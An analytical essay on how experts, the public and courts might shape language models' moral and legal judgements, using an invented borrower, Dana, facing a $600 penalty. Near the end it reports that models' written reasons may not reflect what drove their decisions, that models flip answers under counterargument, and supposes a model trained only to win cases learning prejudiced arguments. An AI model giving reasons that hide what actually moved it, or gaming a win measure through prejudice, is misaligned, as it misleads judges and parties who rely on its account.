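Experts' conclusions may also have little influence on developers. In 2024, Inyoung Cheong, one of Feng's co-authors, published further work with legal experts. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* reports that Cheong and colleagues suggest language models should give facts about particular laws and avoid advice on a user's own situation. Chatbots have since moved in the opposite direction. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), which examined 23 chatbots released since 2023, argues that AI companies have reconfigured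 popular models to refuse less often. Lawyers who read a sample of the conversations found some of the advice poor and occasionally dangerous, partly because the chatbots did not ask for relevant facts. The experts' workshops had included follow-up questions as a possible response, but companies did not have to adopt the experts' recommendations.

### Cost, transparency and revision

The methods need very different amounts of work, and they leave behind different things for outsiders to check:

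| What experts supply | Work in the study | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading cues | One expert sorted word lists and marked 50 cases | The lists, but not what the model relies on instead |
| Factors | Experts' knowledge for the chart, then up to 270 hours of students' time | The chart and the factors that the model finds |
| Criteria | 53 experts wrote about 434 criteria each | The criteria, weights and scores |
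| Views on sample cases | 20 experts took part in six workshops | The cases, the experts' considerations and the public's ratings |

Sorting words takes less work than labelling thousands of cases, but Santosh and colleagues still describe their method as work-intensive, and someone would have to repeat it for every court. A chart takes a lot of work to draft and covers only one area of law. Criteria take the most work here because each scenario needs its own list, although a court that decides many loan disputes could reuse most of one list for all of them.

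Openness can also conflict with good testing. *MoReBench* planned to keep half of its scenarios private so that developers couldn't train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the experts' moral assumptions in those scenarios.

The differences are clearest when the law changes. Suppose a legislature caps late fees at $30. A model trained on past outcomes would need new labels and further training, no matter how well an expert had removed the misleading cues. An expert could add the cap to a chart in a few minutes, and a simple comparison of numbers would apply it. An expert could rewrite a criterion just as quickly, but this would have no effect on the model until someone retrained it or changed its instructions. A collection of sample cases might contain dozens of versions with fees above $30. Someone would have to find and correct them all, but wouldn't have to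 retrain the model, because Feng and colleagues keep the cases outside it.

A chart of factors seems the best starting point for a tool that judges or lawyers use. Dana's lawyer could look at the factors the model had found, see that it had missed the hurried signing, and point this out. She couldn't do this with a model that had only learned to ignore certain words. Experts could then write criteria to test whether the model discusses each factor sensibly, and use sample cases to look for factors missing from the chart.

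### Closer agreement or better decisions?

None of these studies shows that expert help led to morally better decisions. Santosh and colleagues measured overlap with paragraphs that experts had marked, and accuracy in predicting what the Court did. Mumford and colleagues measured agreement with students' labels. *MoReBench* measured how many of the experts' criteria a model satisfied, and Feng and colleagues planned to collect ratings of chatbot responses. Raina and colleagues found that an expert's description of the legal test improved a model's written reasoning, but their students judged the reasoning by comparing it with the Court's.

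Closer agreement with experts still has some value. Hardly anyone would dispute that it is better for a model to rely on the size of Dana's penalty than on the word "represented". On contested questions, such as how much other borrowers' access to credit should count against her, agreement is much weaker evidence that a decision is better, because it shows this only if the experts are right or have some special claim to decide.

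A more direct test would compare the same model with and without the experts' help. Researchers could have it decide 100 new loan disputes both ways, then show each pair of decisions, with the case file and both sides' arguments, to reviewers including borrowers, lenders and contract lawyers. The reviewers should not have helped to develop the model or know which decision was which. If every group usually preferred the decisions made with expert help, that would be good evidence of an improvement. If only the lawyers did, the experts might simply have taught the model to decide as lawyers would.

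## Does expertise confer authority over a model's moral standards?

Suppose a developer asks a panel of contract lawyers how much other borrowers' access to credit should count against Dana, the invented borrower with the $600 late-payment penalty, and trains a model on their answer. Dana could object that the lawyers are no more likely than anyone else to be right about this, and also that nobody authorized them to decide it. Evidence that the lawyers reason well would weaken her first objection but not her second.

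### Three kinds of expertise

"Domain expert" can refer to people who know quite different things:

| Expertise | Who might have it | What it could establish in Dana's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowing the law | A contract lawyer or judge | Which penalties courts in her state have refused to enforce |
| Reasoning well about morality | A moral philosopher | Whether the argument for enforcing the penalty would also justify results that the court rejects |
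| Knowing how a decision affects people | A debt adviser, a lender or a borrower | What a $600 penalty does to someone on Dana's income, and whom lenders would turn away without it |

If a domain expert is someone with trained knowledge of the subject, the term easily covers lawyers, and it covers moral philosophers if morality is part of the subject. It fits borrowers poorly, because they know the effects of legal decisions from experience rather than training.

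People who know how decisions affect others may also find it hard to write down what they know. Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014) argue in *Rethinking Moral Expertise* that the debate over moral experts has stalled because of how people understand expertise. Their account draws on tacit knowledge (roughly, know-how that people can't fully put into words). A debt adviser with hundreds of past clients might recognise a ruinous loan at once but be unable to list her reasons. She would probably contribute more by discussing sample cases than by writing criteria.

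Other lawyers can check a lawyer's claim about precedent, and researchers can compare an adviser's prediction with what happens to borrowers. It is much less clear how anyone could check a claim about how much weight access to credit should have. A lawyer might know every penalty case and still have poor judgement about what is fair. If anyone has expertise about that weight, the obvious candidates are people who are good at moral reasoning.

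### Are there moral experts?

In 1940 the philosopher C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no business telling people what they ought to do, because they have no special information about right and wrong. Peter Singer disagreed in *Moral experts* (1972).

Singer argued in *Writings on an Ethical Life* that working out what one ought to do requires gathering information, selecting what is relevant, combining it with a basic moral position and watching for one's own bias. Someone who enjoys meat, for example, should be suspicious of an argument that eating it is fine. Singer thought that none of this is easy, and that a person who knows moral concepts and arguments and has ample time should reach a soundly based conclusion more often than a person who doesn't. He concluded that "moral expertise would seem to be possible".

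This modest claim about how often people get things right seems plausible, but the advantages Singer lists do not belong only to philosophers. A judge who hears both sides and takes a month over her judgment also has plenty of information, argument and time. A current language model has processed far more moral argument than any person could read, so a developer might claim that the model meets some of these conditions too, although it is unclear whether it understands the arguments.

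Decades later, Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, considered whether he had misrepresented Broad. Broad's essay was about wartime tribunals that had to decide whether a man's objection to military service was a matter of conscience. Broad thought it almost impossible to judge this rationally, which he considered a strong reason not to have such tribunals. So he gave moral advice about a legal institution in the same essay in which he said that giving such advice wasn't a philosopher's job. But Broad had also written that ethical theory helps people act rightly no more than the mathematics of a golf ball's flight helps them play golf. Singer concluded that Broad thought philosophers had the tools to help with some practical questions but would rarely be of use. These tools included clearing up confused moral concepts and checking whether people's moral beliefs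 form a coherent system.

Singer argues that looking for coherence is not morally neutral, and much of his own work looks for it. For example, most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but most of them do not condemn people who fail to give a similar amount to save a child in a poor country. These beliefs at least appear to conflict.

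But as Singer accepts, someone who sees the conflict can give up either belief. Similarly, a philosopher might point out that a judge who enforces Dana's penalty refused to enforce a similar one against a small business. The judge then has to find a relevant difference or change her mind about one of the cases, but she can't tell which one from the inconsistency alone.

Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Singer, although he rejects four common arguments for it:

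- Moral philosophers disagree extremely about moral matters.
- There is no clear way to identify moral experts.
- Nobody can be an expert in something that is not objective.
- Ordinary people do not follow moral experts' advice.

He argues that modern moral philosophers ultimately base even their most developed theories on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. Philosophers therefore have no separate source of moral knowledge.

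This is a good reason to doubt a philosopher whose theory contradicts what nearly everyone believes, but it doesn't show that everyone is equally good at working out what the shared precepts imply in a hard case. Linguists depend on ordinary speakers to tell them which sentences sound right, but they are better than most speakers at stating the rules of grammar. Archard allows that philosophers may have a similar, limited expertise, because they alone can fully develop a set of moral judgements. In *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, Gordon (2014) claims to refute Archard's main argument.

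*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries, found that the vast majority agree with Singer that moral expertise exists and think that philosophical training helps people acquire it. They disagree about what this expertise consists of. They also have a stake in the answer, so it would be better to test their moral judgement than to ask them about it.

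### Do philosophers judge more consistently?

One such test is whether philosophers resist influences that everyone agrees are irrelevant, such as the order in which they read two cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, used pairs of cases like these:

- Switch: a runaway boxcar is heading for five people. Someone diverts it onto a side-track, where it kills one person.
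- Push: someone saves the five by pushing a person into the boxcar's path, which kills that person.

Among philosophers, 54 per cent rated the two acts as equally good or bad when they read Switch first, and 73 per cent did when they read Push first. The figures for academics in other fields were almost the same, at 55 and 71 per cent. The order matters because people who have just condemned the push tend to judge the switch more harshly, while people who have just approved of the switch still condemn the push.

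The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it, which would explain why pushing is worse. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first, but only 46 per cent did after reading Push first. He suspects that some philosophers judged the cases and then chose a principle to fit.

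A larger study did not replicate this effect on principles. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 59 per cent endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62 per cent after reading it second. Order still affected judgements about the cases themselves, about as much for philosophers as for the others.

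They also tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Programme A saves 200 of them for certain, and Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Some participants read instead that 600 people will die under A, and that under B there is a one-in-four chance that nobody will die. The programmes are the same in both versions, and both save 200 people on average. These are the percentages who chose the gamble in the first scenario they read, which for some was a similar one about a nuclear accident:

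| Wording | Philosophers | Other academics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number who will die | 79% | 83% |
| Number saved | 32% | 43% |

A gap of 47 percentage points means that the wording alone determined the answers of at least 47 per cent of the philosophers. Philosophers who said they were experts on these effects did no better, and neither did participants whom the researchers had told to reflect and consider other descriptions of the case.

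One could reply that it may be rational to treat the two descriptions differently, because "200 people will be saved" might mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that if this explained the results, people would have kept responding to the wording in the same way in the second scenario they read. Instead, their answers moved towards the ones they had just given.

A better reply is that the experiment gave philosophers little chance to use their skills. The group told to reflect spent a median of 98 seconds on the first boxcar case. Singer's argument was about people who have ample time and use it to gather information and examine arguments. The study is therefore better evidence against trusting a philosopher's first reaction than against trusting a conclusion she has defended against critics for months.

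In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann later tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. Framing shifted both groups' judgements overall. The shift was somewhat smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not significant. In one case, a question about diverting a shark mentioned either the five swimmers who would be saved or the one who would be killed, and the wording significantly affected only laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann take this as an advantage for philosophers in that case. That inference seems too quick, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another without the groups differing significantly from each other.

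A developer who asks experts to label cases or write criteria could apply these results by showing each expert the cases in a different random order and giving some of them a reworded version. If the experts' answers vary with the order or wording, the labels partly reflect how the developer presented the cases.

### Do judges?

Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, compared 45 criminal judges and 60 criminal lawyers with 64 members of the public. Participants read short stories in which one character harms another, either on purpose or by accident. Half of them read gruesome descriptions of the harm and the other half plain ones. They then rated how wrong the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how severe the harm was, each from 1 to 9. The effect size in the table is roughly the share of the variation in ratings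 that the difference between the groups explains:

| Rating | How judges and lawyers differed from the public | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongness | Gruesome wording made no detectable difference to them, but made the public's ratings harsher | 0.07 |
| Punishment | They gave less for accidents and about the same for intentional harm | 0.18 |
| Severity | They rated accidental harm as less severe and intentional harm about the same | 0.20 |

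The first result counts in favor of legal expertise, since a vivid description of a wound doesn't make the act that caused it any worse. It is also relevant to jury trials, where judges can already exclude evidence likely to cause unfair prejudice.

Baez and colleagues also describe judges and lawyers as less biased about accidental harm, but this is harder to accept for the severity ratings. The accidental and intentional stories described equivalent harms, so a person rating only the damage should have scored them the same. All three groups rated the intentional harms as more severe, which Baez and colleagues call the "harm-magnification effect". Judges and lawyers agreed with the public about intentional harms but gave accidental ones lower scores. The gap between their two scores therefore appears to be wider than the public's, which would make them more biased on this measure.

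The gap may not be a bias. Baez and colleagues suggest that being hurt on purpose could involve an extra, symbolic injury, and that legal training may make people more sensitive to it. When rating punishments, judges and lawyers may also have simply applied what they knew of criminal law, which usually treats accidents much more leniently than deliberate harm. A member of the public who thinks a careless driver deserves a long sentence for killing someone has a harsher moral view, but it isn't obviously a mistake.

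It is also unclear whether legal work caused the differences. Years of experience had no significant association with either judges' or lawyers' ratings. People who are less affected by gruesome details may be more likely to choose criminal law.

Even if legal training does make people resistant to gruesome wording, this would show only that it removes one source of error, not that their remaining judgements are good. A judge who gave every defendant the maximum sentence would also be unaffected by wording and order. But if a person's answer to the same question changes with the wording, at least one of the answers must be wrong, assuming the question has a right answer. It is therefore easier to show with such tests that an expert's judgement is unreliable than that it is good.

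### Would better judgement give experts a mandate?

Even a perfectly reliable panel would face Dana's second objection. In *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, Dowding (2023) distinguishes two reasons for accepting somebody's authority. An engineer has content authority about a bridge because people accept what she says on the basis of her superior knowledge, even if they can't follow her reasons. A body has governance authority when people accept its decisions because somebody has to decide and they generally benefit from having that body do it.

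Dowding argues that ethics bodies have only governance authority. For example, the law required the British committee that advised the government on animal experiments to have a certain number of doctors or vets and at least one lawyer, but it did not require a philosopher. A hospital or university ethics committee can stop research, but its power comes from its place in the organisation and the rules it applies, and people can usually appeal its decisions. A commission that advises a government has to give arguments, and the government remains responsible for what it does with them.

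The contrast with other experts is slightly less clear than this suggests, since governments also ignore economists, and most people would take advice from a friend with good moral judgement. But Dowding's distinction is useful for the developer's panel. The lawyers have content authority about which penalties courts have struck down, but not about how to weigh Dana's interests against other borrowers', and no legislature or court has asked them to decide that.

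Archard thinks that even if philosophers have some moral expertise, autonomy and democracy give them a further reason not to want other people to defer to it. A borrower who has to accept a result because experts said so has lost some control over the rules she lives under, even if the experts were right.

One reply is that judges, often unelected, already settle contested moral questions. Lord Hughes decided that a defendant's own moral opinions would no longer count in the English test of dishonesty. If it is acceptable for a few judges to decide this for a whole country, it may seem odd to object when a panel that includes judges decides something similar for a model.

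The reply leaves out where judges get their authority. They hold a public office, hear both sides and publish their reasons. A higher court can overrule them, and Parliament could restore the old test of dishonesty by passing a statute. These checks are weaker in some cases. For example, Congress cannot reverse the US Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution by passing an ordinary law. A retired judge who joins a developer's panel still knows the law, but she no longer has these powers or constraints. Her view about access to credit might also affect loan disputes in many places at once, including some where courts have taken a different view.

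The comparison with judges suggests that a panel could have a better claim to be heard if it published its criteria and disagreements and let anyone affected challenge them. It could also defer to courts and legislatures on every point they have decided. For example, if a legislature capped late fees at $30, the panel would accept that cap, whatever penalty it considered fair.

Philosophers could contribute without claiming the authority to decide. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, thinks they can help the public make more informed choices, even as people continue to disagree about how to weigh various theoretical costs and benefits. In Dana's case, a philosopher could explain what a court commits itself to by enforcing the penalty or refusing to, but would leave the choice to the judge.

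### Asking the public instead

A developer could also ask the public which principles a model should follow. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. In their experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, about 1,000 American adults submitted 1,127 proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals.

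The organisers turned the widely supported statements into a list of principles and trained a model on it. About half of the ideas in the list overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test than a model trained on Anthropic's principles, and did about as well on language and mathematics. This suggests that a company can use public input without making its model less capable.

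Public input of this kind only partly answers Dana's second objection. A thousand people chosen to resemble the population have a better claim to speak for it than a panel of lawyers. But nobody elected them, and the organisers decided how to choose the participants, how much agreement a statement needed and what to do with the result.

The method also works least well on contested questions, where a court would most need help. Participants were divided over a proposed statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights, and over another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, so neither made the list. Whether Dana should bear a harsh penalty so that other people can borrow is a conflict of roughly this kind. A list of widely shared principles might include an instruction to be fair to her, but both she and the lender would accept that, so it would not settle their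 dispute.

Borrowers, lenders and debt advisers could add facts that neither a national sample nor a panel of lawyers would know, such as how often a single penalty leads to a second loan. They should not have the final say on the weights either, because they have a stake in the result. A legislature or an appeal court has the clearest claim to set the weights. If neither has done so, a developer should leave the question open for the judge.

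### Who decides what researchers may build?

The question of authority also arises before anyone uses a model in court. In 2019 Chen and colleagues published a paper on a model that predicts prison terms, which they built from published records of China's Supreme People's Court. Leins and colleagues asked whether the paper should have been published, who should have decided this and on what basis.

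Leins and colleagues object, among other things, that the paper mentions no ethical review and no contact with defendants or court officials about the use of the records. The researchers had removed first names, but surnames and places could still identify people. Leins and colleagues think that involving the relevant legal authorities would have helped the researchers interpret the data and learn how courts might use the model. They also suggest that algorithms arguably shouldn't be used at all for decisions about human freedom.

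Leins and colleagues are less sure who should enforce such limits. When a Dutch virologist found a way to make bird flu spread between ferrets, his government made him apply for an export licence before he could publish. Computer science has nothing comparable. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for research on language processing, adopted a code of ethics, and one of its conferences began reserving the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. But Leins and colleagues doubt that the association should act as an ethical gatekeeper, or that it has the resources to.

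*On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text* (Tsarapatsanis and Aletras, 2021) gives three arguments in defence of the prison-term research. Tsarapatsanis is a legal scholar and Aletras a computer scientist. Both had worked on an early model that predicted human rights decisions, so they know the field well but are not neutral about it.

They argue mainly from academic freedom. They propose a presumption in favour of research that objectors can overcome only by showing that harm is significantly probable. The presumption seems reasonable for analysing public records. Putting the whole burden on critics is harder to defend, because the researchers usually know more than anyone else about what their model can do and who has asked for it.

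Tsarapatsanis and Aletras also argue that ethical norms differ between countries, and that the demanding view of privacy Leins and colleagues apply is common in the European Union and Australia but in the minority worldwide. An older tradition values publishing court judgments so that the public can see how the state uses its power. Their argument is a fair warning against treating one region's privacy law as universal. But if local norms matter, that is also a reason to consult Chinese defendants and court officials, as Leins and colleagues wanted.

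Finally, they warn against moralism, by which they mean holding research to moral standards beyond the law and minimal norms such as not harming others. This argument does little to answer the worry about sentencing, because if a biased prediction led a judge to impose a longer sentence, it would harm the defendant by anyone's standard. The two sides' real disagreement is about how likely this was.

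Tsarapatsanis and Aletras considered the chance of an unacceptable use in court small, or "almost completely theoretical", and said there was no evidence that the Chinese authorities intended such a radical reform. They also acknowledged that they were "in no way experts" on Chinese law and politics. This gap matters because their argument depended on a prediction about Chinese courts. Leins and colleagues, whose critique they were answering, had also presented some contrary evidence by reporting that Chen's own paper suggested using the model to help judges check other judges' decisions.

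Later events count against part of the prediction. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court told Chinese courts to develop AI that assists judges, but forbade the AI to decide cases. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras were right that courts would not soon hand sentencing over to a program, at least as official policy. But Leins and colleagues had also worried about a model that only informs judges, and assistance of that general kind became official policy within two years of the reply. This does not show that a court used Chen's model or that anyone received an unjust sentence because of it.

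Academic freedom could still justify publishing the research. It protects research into whether a model can predict prison terms, but it doesn't cover a court's decision to adopt the model. Chen and colleagues would need no one's permission to report that past sentences were harsh, but that freedom gives them no authority over how long future defendants spend in prison.

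## Should the moral decision stay with a human judge?

Valvoda and colleagues would leave moral decisions in court to human judges, however well experts had trained a model to make them. They would have legal NLP researchers concentrate on modelling lawyers instead.

### Modelling lawyers

Their main reason is that a lawyer's success is easier to measure than a judge's. If Dana hires a lawyer to fight her $600 penalty, researchers can see whether the court refused to enforce it, even if they disagree about whether it should have.

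Most legal datasets are a poor basis for modelling lawyers because judges wrote the text in them. Valvoda and colleagues suggest training models to predict what a lawyer would claim, or collecting briefs, which contain evidence as well as arguments. A model given both sides' briefs could estimate Dana's chance of winning with a given argument.

Briefs would also help models find precedents. In a common test, researchers remove the citations from a judgment and ask a model which cases are missing. But judges cite the cases that support their decision, so the test leaves out many precedents that the losing side relied on.

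Valvoda and colleagues also think modelling lawyers is less dangerous than modelling judges. Lawyers don't make law, competing firms can choose different tools, and a client who gets bad advice from a firm's tool can leave the firm or sue it for malpractice.

### Is winning a good measure?

Winning is hard to measure. Most disputes settle, and a lawyer with strong cases will win more often whatever her skill. To find out which of two arguments works better, researchers would have to try each in the same case, but a court decides each case only once. Developers would probably need a stand-in for the judge, such as a model that predicts which arguments judges accept, which would mean modelling judges again, including their prejudices.

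Suppose the lender's argument about its costs wins 50 per cent of the time, and adding a hint that single mothers are bad with money raises that to 60 per cent. A model trained only to win would learn to add the hint, and its gain of ten percentage points would be due entirely to prejudice.

A persuasive model can also influence the moral decision even when the judge formally makes it. Suttle and Lillis studied this with models as judges, but human judges have noticed the problem too. *Judges given guidance on spotting AI-generated submissions* (Simpson, 2025) reports that English guidance from April 2025, since replaced, warned of submissions that seem "highly persuasive and well written" but contain obvious errors on closer inspection. In Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*, a High Court judge describes convincing documents that turn out, "when you know the area",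 to cite invented cases. A judge can look up a citation, but she has to rely on the other side's lawyer to point out anything missing from an account of what is fair.

Often there is no such lawyer. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that about three-quarters of civil cases in US state courts involve someone who can't afford one. In debt collection cases at the Los Angeles Superior Court, only 6 per cent of defendants respond. A language model acting as a lawyer could help someone like Dana a great deal, which is perhaps the best argument for the proposal. But companies that buy debts may use AI to file more claims, and if they alone had good AI lawyers, cases would become even more one-sided.

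An advocate has to predict which moral considerations will move a judge and be able to argue either side. This is different from weighing those considerations acceptably, so in a lawyer's tool, the moral sense that experts help develop would be most useful as a limit on advocacy. For example, experts could train the model not to use the hint about single mothers, even though it wins cases.

### The case for automated judges

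Some legal scholars would automate judges as well. Valvoda and colleagues describe a view that more data, better models and more computing power will eventually produce a system that can answer any legal question correctly and immediately. They trace this view to work by Benjamin Alarie and others. People could not contest the system's decisions directly, and courts would be unnecessary.

In a softer version, which they associate with Alarie and with Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, a few human policymakers would set goals, such as reducing traffic accidents by 40 per cent. Models would then design and apply rules to meet those goals. Someone who objected to a rule would have few or no chances to appeal and would have to complain to the policymakers.

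The argument for automation looks strongest when compared with how courts perform now. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases that the Los Angeles court had decided by default because the defendant had put up no defence. In 4 per cent, a major defect, such as a claim that was too old, should have prevented any judgment. In 10 per cent, the court should have awarded less. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, and the average file has 55 pages. Even Valvoda and colleagues say that refusing to use language technology in law could be a moral failure, like withholding a new medical treatment.

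Research on bail offers similar evidence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a model to predict which defendants would fail to appear or commit a crime if a judge released them before trial. Judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48 per cent risk. In simulations, following the model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent. But another study in the review found that a risk score already in use made more errors than judges and was unnecessarily harsh.

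Even a perfect prediction doesn't settle how much risk justifies jail. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will miss her trial, *d* the harm of detaining someone who would have come back, and *r* the harm of releasing someone who won't. Detention does less expected harm if *pr* is greater than (1 − *p*)*d*, which means that

*p* > *d* / (*d* + *r*).

If needless detention is three times as bad as a missed trial, a court should detain a defendant only if the risk of a missed trial is above 75 per cent. If it is a third as bad, the threshold is 25 per cent. A defendant with a 50 per cent risk would be released under the first threshold and detained under the second.

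Casey and Niblett's policymakers could choose *d* and *r* openly and apply them to everyone, which is arguably fairer than letting each judge use her own. But this approach works best when someone can state the goal as a number, and it is hard to see how to do that for a question such as which punishments are cruel.

### What if models were as good as judges?

Valvoda and colleagues think three problems would remain even if models did legal work as well as people. One is concentrated power, which would be a problem even with a system that had never made a mistake. Judges mostly work separately and can check one another, whereas whoever controlled a single national system could change the result for every borrower with one update.

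They also expect the legal system to become more brittle. Suppose 1,000 loan disputes depend on the same point, and a judge or model has a 5 per cent chance of getting it wrong. If 1,000 judges decided independently, about 50 borrowers would get the wrong decision, and the conflict with the other 950 decisions would be easy to notice. If one model decided every case in the same way, there would be a 95 per cent chance that every decision was right and a 5 per cent chance that all 1,000 were wrong. The expected number of errors is 50 either way, but the model's errors would come all at once, with no conflicting decisions to reveal them.

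The contrast is less sharp in practice, because judges follow the same precedents and so don't err independently. A model that never erred would also avoid the problem, though it would still be vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks. But a model only as good as a judge will sometimes err, and nobody could show that a model never errs when the standard is contested. Valvoda and colleagues therefore want courts to keep a variety of adjudicators, human or machine.

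The third problem is accountability. In *State v. Loomis*, a US defendant complained that he couldn't examine the proprietary risk tool that had contributed to his sentence. The court rejected his argument because the data the tool used were public. According to Valvoda and colleagues, courts in such cases also rely on an identifiable trial judge being responsible for the decision. Without a trial judge, that reasoning fails, and the researchers, the engineers and the company could all blame each other.

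A legislature could name an official to answer for the system, as a minister answers for a department. That would help with general failures, but an official responsible for so many decisions could hardly explain to Dana why she had lost.

Valvoda and colleagues add that a machine never has to live under the law it makes. This objection seems weaker, because few judges take out loans like Dana's, so most never have to live under their own rulings on such loans either.

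One compromise is to let software decide cases in the lowest courts and keep human judges for appeals. Judges would still shape precedent, but the arrangement would protect only those who appeal. If most people sued over a debt never respond, few are likely to appeal.

Public distrust may prove a less lasting objection. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that people consider machine adjudication less fair than human judging. But Sir Geoffrey Vos, until recently one of England's most senior judges, thinks the public will probably accept AI-made decisions in time, according to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). Even if he is right, the concerns about power and accountability would remain.

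### Do a model's reasons explain its decision?

In 2024, Valvoda and colleagues wrote that legal models could not give reasons for their decisions. This is true of a model that only returns probabilities, but current general models can write pages of reasons for any ruling. The important question now is whether those reasons reflect how the model reached its answer.

Worledge and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that models' explanations do not necessarily reflect the reasoning behind their answers. Suppose a clerk gives a model Dana's file and remarks that the lender seems to be exploiting her. The model might rule for Dana because of the remark but write only about the gap between the $600 penalty and the lender's $15 loss, so nobody reading the ruling could tell that the remark had influenced it.

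Judges, like models, can give misleading reasons for their decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on American trademark cases in which judges claimed to weigh up to 13 factors but seemed to use only two. Rejecting models for this fault would be unfair, since judges share it.

A judge's published reasons commit her to a principle. If she writes that a penalty of 40 times the lender's loss is unconscionable, the next borrower can quote it back to her, and an appeal court can reject the principle. A model's reasons have no such effect unless a court adopts them.

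How much faithfulness matters depends on how the reasons will be used. An appeal court mainly needs to know whether they support the result, but someone looking for prejudice needs to know what produced the decision, and well-written reasons can make that harder to find out.

In *Generative Misinterpretation* (Harvard Journal on Legislation, 2026), Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein argue that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. They say people accept judicial opinions because the judge has worked in a principled way from legal sources to a conclusion. Enthusiasts for models treat a persuasive opinion as proof of such a process, but their experiments show that a model can write persuasively without it.

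Using a language model to make moral judgements leaves two gaps. The reliability gap is that small changes to the prompt or the system can reverse the model's answer, which makes asking it like surveying one person with improvised questions. The epistemic gap is that even a consistent method may measure the wrong thing. A large, careful survey of people who eat breakfast cereal would show what they believe about the sun's temperature, but not how hot the sun is. Similarly, a model might always call a penalty unconscionable, but its answers might reflect only how people tend to write about penalties.

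Better models may close the reliability gap. Researchers can narrow the epistemic gap for questions about ordinary usage by comparing models with people, as Patel and colleagues did for reasonable amounts. Such comparisons won't help with moral questions that public opinion can't settle. Grimmelman and colleagues are more hopeful about lawyers' work and can imagine supervised models helping to draft contracts and briefs.

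### Moving the judgement into the prompt

Coan and Surden (2024) argue in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* that even a reliable model would leave somebody with a moral choice to make. Under their proposed "law of conservation of judgment", using a model moves the judgement to another person or stage but does not remove it. Someone still has to choose the model, word the question and decide how the model should interpret the law.

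Their simplest example concerns the Third Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids quartering soldiers in private houses in peacetime without the owner's consent. They asked ChatGPT and Claude whether the amendment would stop a state governor from moving into someone's home. ChatGPT answered no, because a governor is not a soldier, while Claude answered yes, because the amendment protects homes from the government. A judge could defend either reading, but might not realise there was a choice after asking only one model.

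They then asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to decide two Supreme Court cases, *Dobbs* on abortion and another on affirmative action in university admissions:

| Instruction | Result |
| --- | --- |
| No method of interpretation | Both models followed precedent and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action |
| Decide as a liberal who reads the Constitution as evolving | The same |
| Decide by the Constitution's original meaning | Both models overruled the precedents |

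When Coan and Surden replied with standard counterarguments, both models consistently changed their answers. In a longer version, *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, they write that any first-year law student could have made these arguments. If a model always yields to counterarguments, its answer depends on which side argues last.

These models are old, and newer ones may be harder to sway. The effect of the instructions would still matter, because whether to read a constitution by its original meaning is itself a moral and political question, and the more faithfully a model follows instructions, the more its answer depends on the prompt.

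For example, one court's software might prompt a model to enforce Dana's clause unless it is unconscionable, while another's might prompt it to decide whether the clause treats her fairly. The first prompt makes it harder for Dana to win. If a company wrote that prompt for a thousand courts, it would have made a moral choice for all of them, perhaps without any judge seeing it.

The "law" is doubtful if taken literally, because one prompt could replace a thousand separate judgements. Coan and Surden accept that the comparison with physics is rough and that judgement can become more concentrated. Valvoda and colleagues see that concentration as the danger of a single system. Coan and Surden still recommend that judges use models for research, drafting and testing their reasoning against counterarguments.

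### Do judges defer to machine advice?

Keeping a human judge achieves little if she accepts whatever the model recommends. Valvoda and colleagues worry that people will overestimate these tools and defer to them. The evidence from courts so far, mostly about risk scores in American criminal cases, gives little support to this fear.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such scores have had at most modest effects. In one laboratory study, participants who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases. In the first randomised trial in real courts, judges who saw a risk score followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, though they might have made most of the same decisions without it. They made about as many errors as judges who did not see the score. Another study found that a tool's recommendations became less influential over time.

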